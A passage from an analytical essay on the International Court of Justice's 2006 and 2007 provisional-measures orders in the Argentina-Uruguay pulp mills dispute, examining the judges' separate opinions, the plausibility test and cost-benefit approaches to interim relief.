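Vinuesa (2006), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Vinuesa*, also looked for a middle course. He first conceded that Argentina had not proved that authorizing and building the mills had, in themselves, already done irreparable harm to the environment. He agreed with paragraph 78 that Uruguay bore all the risks of a later ruling against it. He also agreed that the mills could not create a fait accompli and that Argentina could make a new request.

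Vinuesa's concession about the fait accompli weakened his position. If the Court could still order Uruguay to demolish a finished mill, he could not object to construction merely because it would settle the mill's location. He needed to identify a harm that would occur before the judgment and that demolition would not undo.

His first disagreement was over construction. He accused the majority of treating it as a "neutral or innocent step" with no consequences for the river. The majority did not use those words in the order, and had said only that Argentina had not shown that construction threatened irreparable damage. But Vinuesa had a point, since pulp mills are built to be run, and he thought the doubt about future harm was "inexorably linked" to the continuing work. Uruguay answered that DINAMA could still refuse an operating permit. Vinuesa did not discuss how likely that was, but a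 regulator would probably find it much harder to refuse a permit for a finished mill of this size than for one that had not been built.

Vinuesa also applied a lower standard of proof than the majority, which wanted evidence suggesting that pollution would cause irreparable damage. In his view, Argentina had to prove only that the works had created "a reasonable basis of uncertainty" about their probable negative effects, and it had done so. He took this standard from the precautionary principle, which he regarded as a binding rule of general international law.

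Many lawyers would have disputed that in 2006, but Vinuesa said the judges did not need to settle it. In his view, Argentina and Uruguay had already built the principle into the 1975 Statute, because it requires them to assess works through CARU before going ahead. He inferred this from the structure of a treaty seventeen years older than the Rio Declaration, but the inference is reasonable, since a duty to consult about works that might cause damage makes sense only if states have to act before they are certain. It is less clear that the treaty requires them to stop building until the uncertainty is gone. In its final judgment, the International Court of Justice (2010) accepted a precautionary approach but did not reverse the burden of proof.

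As evidence of uncertainty, Vinuesa cited Uruguay's statements at the hearing that there was no final environmental assessment of the mills' operation and that it had not yet authorized ENCE to build. He also complained that the majority never explained how it had weighed the documents. His complaint is fair, because in paragraph 75 the majority rejects Argentina's evidence on pollution without discussing any of it.

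Vinuesa could have used more of the evidence in the record. Sands had pointed out that the environmental assessment for the CMB mill contained only four paragraphs on fish and fisheries. These were copied from the introduction to a popular booklet published by CARU, but left out the third most numerous kind of fish. Raúl Estrada Oyuela, who had led Argentina's side in the joint technical group, said that large shoals of migrating fish bred just downstream of the two sites. He added that Orion would produce a million tonnes of pulp a year, twice as much as Botnia's biggest mill in Finland. This evidence suggests that ENCE had not investigated the risk to fish very thoroughly, which would count in Argentina's favour under Vinuesa's standard, although it doesn't show that the mills would harm the fish.

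Vinuesa concluded that the need for an order was urgent, drawing on the case about Denmark's bridge over the Great Belt, which the majority had cited for a different purpose. Finland had feared that the bridge would block its drill ships and oil rigs. In 1991 the Court refused to stop the work because Denmark had promised that nothing would obstruct the channel before the end of 1994, and the judges expected to decide the case by then. They added that an order might have been justified if the obstruction had been due before their judgment. Orion was due to open by the middle of 2007, Uruguay had not promised to keep it idle, and nobody could expect a judgment so soon.

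This is the most convincing part of the dissent, and the majority did not answer it, but it does not fully establish Argentina's case. A bridge that is too low for a ship blocks it from the first day, whereas effluent would infringe Argentina's rights only if it did enough damage. The opening date shows that any harm from Orion could begin before the judgment, but not that the harm would be irreparable. For that, Vinuesa still had to rely on his lower standard of proof.

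### The order Vinuesa wanted

Vinuesa wanted a temporary suspension that would last until Uruguay told the Court it had carried out its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. This was less than Argentina had asked for, and he listed cases going back to 1951 in which the Court had ordered something other than what the parties requested. If Argentina failed to do its part, Uruguay could ask the judges to lift the suspension. He also thought the judges should have encouraged the two states to negotiate and should have sped up the case, as the Court had done in the Great Belt case.

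He defended this order by drawing a distinction that the majority had not. The Court cannot use provisional measures to remedy a past breach, because it would first have to find that a breach had occurred, which is a question for the merits. But it can protect a procedure that the two states still have time to carry out. Uruguay's failure to notify CARU in 2003 would therefore have to wait for the merits, but the states could consult about Orion in 2006, while consultation might still change the design.

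If the two states had started the 390-day treaty procedure on the day of the order, they would have finished in early August 2007, just when Botnia expected to open Orion. With construction paused until then, the mill would have opened about a year late, or less if Argentina had replied quickly. Under the halt that Argentina requested, Botnia could not have resumed work until April 2010.

Vinuesa did not say what should happen if the talks failed, as they probably would have. On Argentina's reading of the treaty, Uruguay would have had to wait for the Court's judgment, and the temporary suspension would have become the long halt, but on Uruguay's reading, Botnia could have resumed construction.

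### Bennouna's objection to the reasoning

Bennouna (2006), in *Separate opinion of Judge Bennouna*, criticized the majority on narrower grounds. He thought the judges should have asked whether the right Argentina claimed appeared to exist before asking whether it was in danger.

The Court can sometimes skip that step. Denmark had accepted that Finnish ships had a right to pass through the Great Belt, so the two countries disagreed only about how far the right went. When Iranian militants held American diplomats in Tehran in 1979, the Court presumed that the United States had the rights it claimed. This was easier because Iran did not appear. In the River Uruguay case, Argentina and Uruguay disagreed about whether a right to prevent construction existed, and both had argued the point at length. Luigi Condorelli, who spoke for Uruguay, had said that the judges could not order a halt unless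 they recognized such a right, at least provisionally.

The majority avoided the issue by saying it could remedy any breach later. Bennouna replied that this "begs the question". He argued that if Argentina had a right to consent to the works and Uruguay finished them without asking, the right would have ceased to exist, and he found it hard to see what could "bring it back to life".

The Court could order Uruguay to demolish the mill, and the two states could then restart the procedure with an empty site. That would restore much of what Argentina had lost, though not the years in which it was entitled to have no mill there. But it would also destroy a working factory, and judges are likely to become more reluctant to order demolition as more of the factory is built. So Bennouna seems correct that a right of prior consent is worth much less after construction, even if demolition remains legally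 possible.

He still voted against a halt, because he could not tell whether Argentina had the right it claimed. He thought that when a treaty is complex, ambiguous or silent on a point, the Court should not settle that point, even provisionally, before the merits stage. He found the evidence here too thin for a provisional answer, and he agreed with the rest of the majority's reasoning.

Bennouna's approach would leave a right of consent unprotected in many of the cases where a builder is about to destroy it, because states mostly go to court over treaties whose meaning is unclear. The Court's later plausibility test is easier to meet, and Argentina's reading of Article 9 would probably have passed it. Bennouna's caution turned out well in this case, though, because the Court held in 2010 that Uruguay had no obligation to refrain from building once the negotiating period was over. A halt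 on that ground would have protected a right that Argentina did not have.

### How many projects "reasonable uncertainty" would stop

Vinuesa's standard of proof is seriously flawed because almost any large project would fail it, including some that would help the river. Alan Boyle, for Uruguay, told the judges that Argentine towns, including Gualeguaychú, were already polluting the river at Fray Bentos with raw sewage. Suppose Argentina had decided to build a plant to treat that sewage. The plant's discharges would also have been somewhat uncertain in advance, so Uruguay could have used Vinuesa's standard to delay a project that would probably have made the river cleaner.

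One problem is that Vinuesa described the standard in two ways. In one passage he asked for reasonable uncertainty about "probable negative effects", which could include effects as minor as a bad smell. In another he wrote of reasonable uncertainty about a risk of irreparable harm. This second test is more demanding and closer to the one in the Rio Declaration, but it does not specify how likely the harm has to be.

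Boyle also criticized the precautionary principle, saying that it can help people identify a risk worth taking seriously, but not decide how to control the risk or how much of it to accept. His example was the 2001 Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, which expressly takes a precautionary approach yet strictly regulates some of these chemicals without banning them outright. The experts had found many gaps in the IFC's draft study, so Boyle went too far when he added that nothing about the mills was uncertain. But he was right that a judge cannot decide from uncertainty alone whether to order a halt, tighter limits on the effluent or more monitoring.

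A defender of Vinuesa could answer that he was applying a treaty in which two states had agreed to examine works on one river together, and wanted a pause only until they had done so. He was not proposing a rule for every factory. This is a good answer, but it means that his argument depends mostly on the missed consultation and rather little on the uncertainty about pollution.

### Whether a pause for consultation avoids the problem

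A suspension tied to consultation would stop far fewer projects. It would not apply to a state that had notified its neighbour, supplied a complete file and negotiated for the required time, even if many scientific questions remained open. A state that had skipped these steps could end the suspension by taking them. Governments would also have a reason to consult early.

The judges would not have needed to decide difficult scientific questions either. They would have had to form a view on whether Uruguay had followed the procedure, which the CARU minutes made fairly clear. Uruguay argued in its defence that the foreign ministers had settled the matter on 2 March 2004 by agreeing that the CMB mill could go ahead, and had later extended the agreement to Orion. Argentina denied that it had ever consented, and nobody produced a signed text. So Vinuesa's order would have required at least a provisional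 judgment against Uruguay on a disputed point, despite his distinction between past breaches and future consultation.

The larger drawback is that consultation might not make the river any safer. Uruguay could have supplied every document, listened to Argentina for 180 days and then built the same mill in the same place. If the mill was going to damage the fish, the suspension would only have postponed the damage. Vinuesa's order avoids stopping everything because it would let the mill open with the doubts about it unresolved. Argentina would have gained better information and a real chance to change Uruguay's mind, which is worth something, but less than a reader might expect from the dissent's precautionary language.

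### Whether a pause would give Argentina a veto

Uruguay's strongest objection was that Argentina wanted a veto. Condorelli said that on Argentina's reading, one state could block a project even if the builder had met all its obligations and the objection came from a hostile and badly informed public. He argued that such a serious limit on sovereignty needed clear words, which the treaty did not contain. Sands had praised the treaty's obligations as detailed and precise, and Condorelli replied that the drafters would then surely have spelled out a ban on construction if they had wanted one.

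Condorelli cited the 1957 Lake Lanoux case, in which an arbitral tribunal refused to give Spain a veto over French works at the lake. The tribunal held that a state needs another's consent only where a rule requiring it is clearly proven. Condorelli also cited the 1997 United Nations convention on international rivers, which lets a state go ahead after notification and negotiation without waiting for the courts. Sands answered that the treaties behind the Lake Lanoux case were much less specific than the 1975 Statute.

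Sands had also avoided the word "veto", speaking of a "no construction" obligation, and under his reading the Court would make the final decision. That difference matters in law but less to an investor, who may not wait several years to learn whether the Court will allow a factory.

Reichler added that in the 31 years since the treaty was signed, neither state had claimed a right to block the other's projects. On the evening between the two hearings, Sands found a book by Edison González Lapeyre, a Uruguayan lawyer who had helped negotiate the treaty and was in court as an adviser to Uruguay. The book explained that CARU could reach a valid decision only if both delegations agreed. The passage did not help Sands much because, as Reichler pointed out, it described how CARU votes and did not say that a state needed CARU's approval to build.

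The objection is convincing against the halt that Argentina requested. It is much weaker against Vinuesa's order, partly because Condorelli, Uruguay's lawyer, conceded that the treaty gave Argentina no veto provided that Uruguay had first met its duties of prevention, full information and negotiation in good faith. A suspension until Uruguay had met the duties to inform, notify and negotiate would have enforced a condition that he accepted.

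Argentina could still have abused such an order. Its 180 days to reply would begin only when it had a complete file, so it could have kept asking for more documents. Vinuesa answered that Uruguay could apply to have the suspension lifted, but this would have drawn the judges into repeated arguments about whether the file was complete. They could have avoided most of these arguments by setting a date after which work could resume unless Argentina produced new evidence of harm.

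Even a short pause might also have driven the companies away. ENCE's 90-day pause in the spring does not prove otherwise, since Reichler said the company had no permission to put up buildings then. But Uruguay's evidence was mostly about a halt for the whole case, which took almost four years, and nobody asked the companies in court whether they could wait one year.

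## A third view: weigh both sides' rights and losses

Judge Ronny Abraham of France voted with the majority, but he thought the Court should have paid more attention to how a halt would affect Uruguay. A halt might have stopped Uruguay from doing something lawful to protect rights that Argentina did not have. In *Separate opinion of Judge Abraham* (2006), he argued that judges could not justify such a restriction without first looking at the strength of Argentina's claim.

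### Abraham's three conditions

Abraham argued that judges who receive a request for provisional measures always face two sets of rights. A state that wants to build something can at least claim every state's freedom to act as it chooses within international law, and an order to stop takes away part of that freedom. He therefore rejected as "illusory" the separation that he believed most legal writers accepted, in which judges assume that the claimed rights exist, ask only whether those rights are in danger, and leave everything else to the merits. He found it "unthinkable" to make a state stop an activity without some reason to believe it was, or would be, unlawful.

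He thought the LaGrand judgment had made the older view untenable. Since 2001, he wrote, the Court "does not suggest: it orders". While most states still regarded provisional measures as recommendations, a government could weigh one against its own interests and ignore it, so it mattered less whether the judges had studied the claim.

*The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) describes a later case that supports him. In 2017 the Court ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars. In 2024 it held that Ukraine had not proved that Russia's ban on the Mejlis was racial discrimination, but that Russia had still broken the 2017 order by keeping the ban. By the same reasoning, if the Court had ordered a halt in 2006, it would have been unlawful for Uruguay to go on building, even though the final judgment found no obligation to refrain from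 construction.

Abraham wanted the Court to satisfy itself of three things before it restricted a state in this way:

1. There is a plausible case that the claimed right exists.
2. One can reasonably argue that the other state's conduct is injuring that right, or is about to.
3. The matter is urgent enough to justify protecting the right from irreparable harm.

A request must meet all three conditions. Argentina's did not meet the third, so Abraham agreed that the judges could refuse the halt without examining the other two.

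Abraham left open how strong the claim had to be. A court could require a particular degree of probability that the right exists, or only that the right not be "patently non-existent". He doubted that the stricter standard was necessary and asked only for arguments that were "sufficiently serious on the merits". Judge Bennouna had made a similar complaint about the majority, but Abraham's test is more useful to a claimant because a serious argument about an unclear treaty can pass it.

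Abraham wrote of weighing the two states' rights against each other, but his three conditions don't require weighing their losses. Uruguay's freedom to act is why Argentina has to show a serious claim. None of the conditions depends on how much a halt would cost Uruguay, so a halt that cost a million dollars would have to pass the same test as one that cost a billion.

### Ranjeva's objection to early judgments

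Judge Raymond Ranjeva of Madagascar also voted to refuse the halt and also started from LaGrand, but drew a different lesson. In *Declaration of Judge Ranjeva*, Ranjeva (2006) objected to the majority's emphasis on how little evidence Argentina had produced. He thought the majority's criticism might be fair on the facts, but that they had overlooked the danger that a binding order could amount to a provisional judgment and influence the judges when they later decided the case. He wanted the Court to start by comparing the purpose of the request with that of the main claim, and to dismiss any request that really asked for an early ruling.

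Ranjeva did not say whether Argentina had made a request of that kind, but in part it had. The no-construction obligation would have barred building until the judgment, so a halt on that ground would have given Argentina the full benefit of the disputed right while the case lasted. A halt to protect fish from effluent is easier to separate from the final ruling.

The Court later made a similar distinction in a dispute over a road that Costa Rica was building beside the San Juan River. According to *Provisional Measures* (Collins, 2016), a report for an association of international lawyers, the judges refused Nicaragua's request for an immediate environmental impact assessment because Nicaragua wanted the same thing from the final judgment. They did not regard its request to stop the roadworks as an attempt to win the case early, but they refused it because they found no urgent risk. So Ranjeva's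 screen would probably have let most of Argentina's request through, and the judges would still have had to decide whether the evidence of danger was good enough.

### How plausibility became a requirement

In 2006, Condorelli argued that the judges had to consider whether Argentina's right existed. Pellet answered that the Court had never required this, and that the 1975 Statute plainly recognized Argentina's rights anyway. Abraham predicted that the Court would have to settle the point "sooner or later", and it did within three years.

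The International Court of Justice (ICJ) adopted Abraham's idea in a case about Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, who was living in Senegal. Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite him under the Convention against Torture, and it asked the Court to make sure that he did not leave the country in the meantime. In its order, the ICJ (2009) said that it should use its power to order such measures only if the rights a party asserts are "at least plausible". Belgium easily met this test because, according to the ICJ summary of the order, its rights rested on "a possible interpretation" of the convention. The Court still refused the request because Senegal had promised to keep Habré there.

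Two years later Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had sent people into a disputed wetland and cut a channel through it. In *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2011), the ICJ found Costa Rica's claim to the land plausible and ordered both states to keep their personnel out, but let Costa Rica send civilian staff to protect the wetland. The Court said that it "may" act only if the rights are plausible, whereas in 2009 it had said "should".

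This worried some of the judges. In an opinion published by the ICJ (2011), Judge Abdul Koroma had misgivings about what looked to him like a new condition that the Court had introduced "unwittingly". Judge Sepúlveda-Amor accepted the condition in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sepúlveda-Amor*, but complained that nobody had defined whether a state had to show that its right was possible, reasonable or probable. He feared that states would argue the whole case at the first hearing to be safe. He also suspected that by letting only Costa Rica send staff, the judges had anticipated a decision in its favour, which is the danger Ranjeva had described.

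In the same case, Judge Christopher Greenwood defined plausible as "something more than assertion but less than proof". Völkerrechtsblog's *Plausibility and the ICJ* (2018), by the barrister Cameron Miles, quotes this as evidence that plausible originally meant little more than possible. Miles argues that the Court has since made the test stricter. In 2017 it found some of Ukraine's terrorism-financing claims against Russia implausible because Ukraine had not produced enough evidence that the funders had the necessary intention or knowledge. In 2018 it also took account of defences that the United States might raise against Iran. Miles thinks that considering defences could go too far, since a state might defeat a request merely by having a credible one.

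If plausibility requires only a possible reading of a treaty, Argentina had one for both its consultation claim and its pollution claim. If it also requires some evidence of a breach, the CARU minutes would probably have been enough on consultation. On pollution, Argentina could show gaps in the companies' studies but little sign that a breach was coming. Under the stricter version, Argentina would therefore have faced much of the same evidence problem it had in showing irreparable harm.

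### The dispute over plausibility since 2024

Judges and lawyers still disagree about what plausibility requires. The article *Genocide Without Intent* describes the test as "shrouded in mystery", seemingly even to members of the Court, and finds it unclear whether a state must show only that the right it claims is plausible or also that a breach of that right is plausible. The uncertainty is greatest in genocide cases, where the final judgment depends on proof of intent. In *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, Beamguard recommends that the Court consistently apply the stricter test, which requires plausible facts as well as a plausible right. Her main example is Ukraine's 2022 case against Russia, in which the Court issued a binding order and later found that it had no jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's core claims.

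The Gambia's case against Myanmar turned out differently. In 2020 the judges found the rights of the Rohingya, a persecuted minority, plausible after reviewing United Nations reports of atrocities. *The World Must Act to Deliver on the "World Court's" Rohingya Ruling* (Khin, 2026) reports that the Court has now decided that Myanmar committed genocide. Neither outcome proves much about the right threshold, since a test that requires less than proof will sometimes protect a claim that later fails.

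Another argument is about whether the Court may refuse a request after looking at only some of the conditions. It now applies five, having added plausibility to the four it applied in 2006. Verfassungsblog's *Pick and Choose at the ICJ* (2025), by Quazi Omar Foysal, criticizes three recent refusals. In 2024 the Court refused Nicaragua's request against Germany and Mexico's against Ecuador because it saw no urgent risk of irreparable harm, without discussing the other conditions. In September 2025 it refused Equatorial Guinea's request against France on plausibility alone. Foysal objects that states cannot predict which condition will decide their case, and that the judges may have to start again if the claimant returns with new facts.

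Abraham had defended this shortcut in 2006, and the ICJ's *Request relating to the Return of Property Confiscated in Criminal Proceedings* (2025) lists him among the judges who heard Equatorial Guinea's request. An opinion on Mexico's request, published by the ICJ (2024), accepts that the conditions are cumulative but denies that the Court can always stop after finding one unmet. Abraham's logic is stronger, because a request that fails one necessary condition fails altogether. But the critics are right that the Court owes the parties some explanation of why it chose that condition.

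Saengkrai and Yüksel found that states had asked for provisional measures in 2 of the Court's 40 cases by 1970, and in 60 of 164 by March 2024. They also found that after LaGrand the Court granted fewer requests in full and more in part, and that it granted noticeably fewer where there was no armed conflict or immediate threat to life. They caution that this pattern does not prove LaGrand was the cause, but it is what one would expect if the judges had taken Abraham's point about binding orders seriously.

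### The Leubsdorf-Posner rule

Some national courts go further than Abraham and compare the two sides' losses. Collins quotes the English judge Leonard Hoffmann, who said a court should choose the course with "the lower risk of injustice" if the court's decision later turns out to have been wrong. A judge can be wrong by stopping someone who was entitled to continue, or by failing to stop someone who was not.

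The American law professor John Leubsdorf (1978), in *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions*, proposed that courts try to minimize the irreparable loss of rights that they should expect from such mistakes. Judge Richard Posner turned this into a formula in *American Hospital Supply* (1986), a dispute between a distributor of medical supplies and a manufacturer that had ended their contract. The court should grant the order if

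P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the claimant is right, Hp is the irreparable loss it will suffer without an order, and Hd is the loss that a wrongful order would cause the other side. The left side is the expected loss from refusing the order, and the right side is the expected loss from granting it. Posner presented the formula as a summary of what American judges already did. His colleague Luther Swygert dissented, partly because he thought such a decision should not depend on a formula.

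The rule can justify granting an order to a claimant who will probably lose the case, if the harm it could suffer is large enough. It can also justify refusing an order to a claimant who will probably win. Some international tribunals weigh losses too, but they favour the side that would have to stop. In *City Oriente v. Ecuador*, a 2008 investment case that Collins cites, the tribunal said that the harm an order prevents must "exceed greatly" the damage it does, whereas Posner's formula requires only that the harm prevented be larger.

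### The mills as a worked example

To apply the rule to the River Uruguay, suppose that the Court had ordered the halt Argentina wanted, which would have lasted about 3.75 years. At Uruguay's figure of $350 million a year for the two mills, a wrongful halt would have cost it about $1.3 billion. That is Hd. Rearranging the formula gives the damage to the river that would justify a halt:

Hp > Hd × (1 − P) / P

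If Argentina had a 5 per cent chance of being right, the damage would have to exceed 19 times Uruguay's loss, or about $25 billion. At 30 per cent it would have to exceed about $3.1 billion. Nobody in the case gave a figure for P, so these percentages are only illustrations, but the answer depends heavily on them. The table also covers an even chance, a one-year pause and the loss of both projects.

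| Effect of the halt | Uruguay's loss (Hd) | Damage needed if P is 5% | If P is 30% | If P is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year pause | $0.35 billion | $6.7 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Halt until final judgment | $1.3 billion | $25 billion | $3.1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Both projects lost | $5.4 billion | $102 billion | $12.6 billion | $5.4 billion |

The last row shows the mills' income over an assumed life of 30 years, discounted at 5 per cent a year because money that arrives later is worth less. Uruguay told the Court that the companies would probably leave if it ordered a halt. If they had left, the halt would have cost roughly four times as much as the simple calculation gives.

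If the companies stay, discounting lowers the estimated loss instead. A halt would have postponed 30 years of income without destroying it, so on the same assumptions a delay of 3.75 years would cost about $0.9 billion, not $1.3 billion. The $350 million figure is probably too high as well. It is Uruguay's own estimate and leaves out what the workers, timber and land would have produced otherwise. It also includes the CMB mill, which ENCE soon abandoned, though the judges could not have known that in July.

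The damage to the river is even harder to price. Argentina said 4,500 tonnes of fish a year were at risk. At $10 a kilogram, which is a guess, losing them forever would cost $45 million a year, or about $0.9 billion at the same discount rate. This equals the discounted cost of the delay, so a halt to save the fishery would have made sense only if there was at least an even chance that the mills would wipe it out. I doubt anyone who had read the evidence in July 2006 would have put the chance that high. But the calculation leaves out tourism, health and wildlife, and it treats a dollar lost by a fisherman in Gualeguaychú like a dollar of Uruguay's national income.

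A single P is also a problem, because Argentina had several claims. It had a good chance of proving that Uruguay had skipped the consultation, and a much smaller chance of proving that the mills would ruin the river. Each claim needs its own probability and its own loss, so it would be a mistake to multiply the high probability of the consultation claim by the large loss from pollution. The loss from a missed consultation is mostly the lost chance to get the mill moved or redesigned.

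In this exercise, Vinuesa's temporary suspension would have cost about a quarter as much as a halt until the final judgment, provided that the companies had been willing to wait. Much weaker evidence would therefore have been enough to justify it. Under the majority's test, however, the court refuses a pause of any length unless the claimant shows an urgent risk of irreparable harm.

### The value of waiting for information

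The formula assumes the judges had to decide once, with the evidence they had. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) studies what changes when a decision-maker can wait and learn more. Developing land may be irreversible, but someone who leaves it alone this year can still develop it next year. The paper shows that developing now has an extra disadvantage, even for someone who does not mind risk, because it gives up the chance to act on later information.

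Suppose a factory would bring a net gain of $10 million if it is harmless and a net loss of $30 million if it is harmful, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful. Building it now has an expected value of $2 million. If a year's delay would reduce the gain to $9 million but reveal whether the factory is harmful, the owner would build only if it is harmless, and the expected value would rise to $7.2 million. If the delay reveals nothing and the owner builds anyway, the expected value falls to $1.2 million. So a delay is worthwhile only if it produces information that could change the decision.

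Much of the useful information about the River Uruguay mills did not depend on a halt, since the IFC finished its study while Botnia was still building. Construction made that information somewhat less valuable, because a half-built mill is harder to move, but it put no effluent into the river. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports a careful second review just before the opening more than a halt in July 2006. It cannot support waiting for evidence that only a working mill could provide.

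The argument also assumes that waiting keeps both options open. If the companies had taken their money to another country, Uruguay could not have got the mills back by winning in 2010. Wrongly halting the mills and wrongly allowing them would then both have been irreversible mistakes, and the judges would again have had to compare how large and how likely each was.

### Why the Court does not balance openly

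The Court has never explained why it avoids this kind of comparison. Article 41 of its Statute would allow one, since it provides for preserving the rights of "either party". Greenwood came close to such a comparison in a 2014 dissent that Collins quotes, warning that the Court must not protect one state's rights "at the expense of undue harm" to the other's. But he also said that the judges should not let the likely outcome of the case influence them at this stage, and P is an estimate of that outcome.

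The main obstacle is probably the effect of publishing a probability. If the Court had announced in July 2006 that Argentina had a 30 per cent chance of winning, both governments would have treated that as a preliminary verdict, and the same judges would later have had to decide the case with an open mind. Saengkrai and Yüksel point out that states already use findings of plausibility in the media, in national courts and in other international organizations. States could make even more use of a percentage.

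Many of the rights that come before the Court are also hard to value in money. A pulp mill has an expected income, but there is no accepted way to weigh the life of a prisoner such as Walter LaGrand against Arizona's interest in carrying out a sentence on time. A state that has agreed to let judges apply a treaty may not have agreed to let them decide whose losses matter more.

National courts can also require a financial guarantee from a claimant who wins a temporary order, which the ICJ has not done. In the United States, the claimant may have to post a bond, and in England it must promise to compensate the other side if the order proves wrong. This reduces the loss from a mistaken halt and discourages weak claims. In 2013, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Russia to release a ship and the people it had detained once the Netherlands provided a €3.6 million guarantee.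 Ten years earlier, one of the tribunal's judges, Anthony Lucky, had suggested that states requesting provisional measures should promise to pay if they lose. Greenwood said that money would usually be neither sufficient nor appropriate in the ICJ's cases.

Compensation would have been more useful than usual in the dispute over the mills, because much of Uruguay's potential loss was financial. If Argentina had promised to pay for a mistaken halt, Uruguay would have had less to fear from one, and Argentina would have had a reason to ask only for the pause it needed. Without such a promise, it is unclear whether Uruguay could have recovered anything. The Court told Uruguay that it would bear the risk if it was wrong to build, and Uruguay would probably have borne the cost of a mistaken halt too.

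## The 2007 order refusing Uruguay's request about the bridge blockades

After defeating Argentina's request in July 2006, Uruguay made its own in November, about Argentine protesters' blockades of the bridges over the river. It asked the Court to order Argentina to take all reasonable steps to end the blockades, to do nothing that would aggravate the dispute, and to do nothing else that might harm the rights Uruguay was defending in the case. The judges heard both states for two days in December and refused the request on 23 January 2007, by fourteen votes to one.

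### The blockades and the Mercosur ruling

Most of the protesters came from Gualeguaychú, about 25 kilometres from the Orion mill. They had first closed roads to the bridges during the South American summer of 2005–06 and stopped in early May, two days before Argentina filed its case.

Uruguay took its complaint about that first round of blockades to Mercosur, a South American trade bloc whose founding treaty promises free movement of goods and services. On 6 September 2006, three arbitrators, from Spain, Uruguay and Argentina, held unanimously that Argentina had failed to take due care to prevent or end the blockades (MERCOSUR, 2006). They understood the residents' alarm, but thought the protests had lost their legitimacy by continuing for more than three months of the busiest season for trade and tourism. They found no evidence that the Argentine government had encouraged the protesters,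 but held that its good faith was no defence because the treaty required measures that worked.

Uruguay had also asked for an order covering future blockades. The arbitrators refused because they thought it would amount to making a new law for one member of the bloc. They expected their ruling to make the limits so clear that nobody would repeat the blockades. Argentina did not appeal, according to the Allard School of Law's summary of the award. But on 20 November, less than eleven weeks after the award, protesters again closed the road to the Fray Bentos bridge. The World Bank's lenders approved finance for Orion the next day (Bekker 2007, *Double Interim Relief Denial in Argentina-Uruguay Pulp Mill Dispute*).

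### What the two governments told the Court

According to the International Court of Justice's order, Uruguay said that the Fray Bentos bridge normally carried 91 per cent of its exports to Argentina and that the blockade there was complete and uninterrupted. Protesters had also closed the other two bridges at times. They planned to stay for at least three months, through the whole tourist season, and Uruguay expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars. Its tourism minister, Héctor Lescano, told Montero and Lacunza (2007), in *URUGUAY-ARGENTINA*, of a smaller loss the previous summer, of $70 million to $90 million, and 116,800 fewer Argentine visitors.

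Argentina described the roadblocks as "sporadic, partial and geographically localized", and said they were on its own roads, not on an international bridge. It preferred persuading the protesters to repressing them, and denied ever encouraging them. It added that trade and tourism between the two countries had grown over the first three quarters of 2006. Those figures were a reasonable answer about the earlier blockades, but they did not cover the new one, which started in the fourth quarter. Argentina's denial that it had encouraged the protesters also looks less firm in hindsight, because Valente (2010) reported in *ARGENTINA-URUGUAY* that President Néstor Kirchner's government had supported them at first and distanced itself later.

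Argentina's best argument was that the protests had not slowed the mill. Botnia had completed 70 per cent of the planned construction. The point was relevant to the legal test, though it was a strange one for Argentina to make, since it had asked the same judges to stop the work six months earlier.

The two governments had swapped arguments. In June, Uruguay had insisted that the Court could act only if a danger was imminent. In December, it asked the judges to consider how urgent the harmful activity was, "not necessarily the harm itself", which is roughly what Argentina had argued about pouring foundations. Argentina had said in June that it would permanently lose its rights if it had to wait for the judgment, but in December it said that money could fully make up for any damage from interrupting the building work.

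### Uruguay's claimed right to build

Argentina first argued that the Court should dismiss the request because the 1975 Statute is about the river, while a right to drive lorries over a bridge comes from the Mercosur treaty, under which Uruguay had already chosen to sue. Uruguay accepted that the Court could not rule on free movement, but said it was defending its right to keep building Orion during the case and its right to have the Court decide the dispute instead of Argentina settling it by pressure.

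The judges agreed with Uruguay on this point. They held that "any right Uruguay may have" to continue building in conformity with the 1975 Statute was part of the case, so they could in principle protect it (paragraph 29). They could also in principle protect its right to have the Court decide the case. A defendant can therefore ask for provisional measures too, and the claimant cannot prevent this by describing the case narrowly.

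The careful wording did not give Uruguay a right to build. Uruguay had argued that the July order confirmed such a right. Argentina replied, more accurately, that the Court had merely declined to decide the matter.

### Why the progress of construction defeated the request

The judges then considered whether the blockades endangered the right to build. They noted that work on Orion had advanced significantly since the previous summer, that Uruguay had granted two more authorizations, and that construction was continuing (paragraph 40). They were therefore not convinced that the blockades threatened irreparable harm to Uruguay's rights under the 1975 Statute, even if the blockades were damaging its economy (paragraph 41). Uruguay also had not shown that any such harm to its rights was imminent (paragraph 42).

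The Court's reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms, because a right to build is in danger only if something may stop the building, and nothing had. But Uruguay could not get help until the blockade began to hinder construction, and by then Botnia might already have decided to leave. The Court allowed Uruguay, as it had allowed Argentina, to make a new request if the facts changed.

Santiago Torres Bernárdez, Uruguay's judge ad hoc, cast the only vote against the order. *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Torres Bernárdez* (2007) called the majority's approach "reductionist" because it left out the economic damage, which was the reason for the request. In his view, the protesters were charging Uruguay a "toll" in lost trade and tourism unless it stopped building. He argued that neither the 1975 Statute nor the Court's procedure required Uruguay to bear these losses, which grew every day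 that construction continued, so the progress at Fray Bentos did not show that Uruguay's right was safe.

He also thought the harm was irreparable, since no judgment could bring the Orion mill back if Botnia abandoned it. He conceded that Botnia had not done so, but said a serious risk was enough. As an example, he cited ENCE, which had moved its planned mill to Punta Pereyra on the River Plate.

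The toll is a good description of what was happening, but it does not quite meet the test. Torres Bernárdez needed a single harm that was both irreparable and likely. The lost trade was certain, or nearly so, but money could make up for it. Losing Orion would have been irreparable, but there was little sign that it was about to happen.

A better argument for his position, which he did not make, is that money repairs a loss only if someone has to pay it. The Court had no authority over the free movement of goods, and the Mercosur arbitrators had held that their rules did not oblige a state to compensate for damage it had already caused. Compensation became possible only if a state failed to comply with an award within a reasonable time. Uruguay's lost tourist seasons were therefore reparable in theory, but it is unclear which court would have made Argentina pay for them.

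### Whether the Court could simply forbid aggravation

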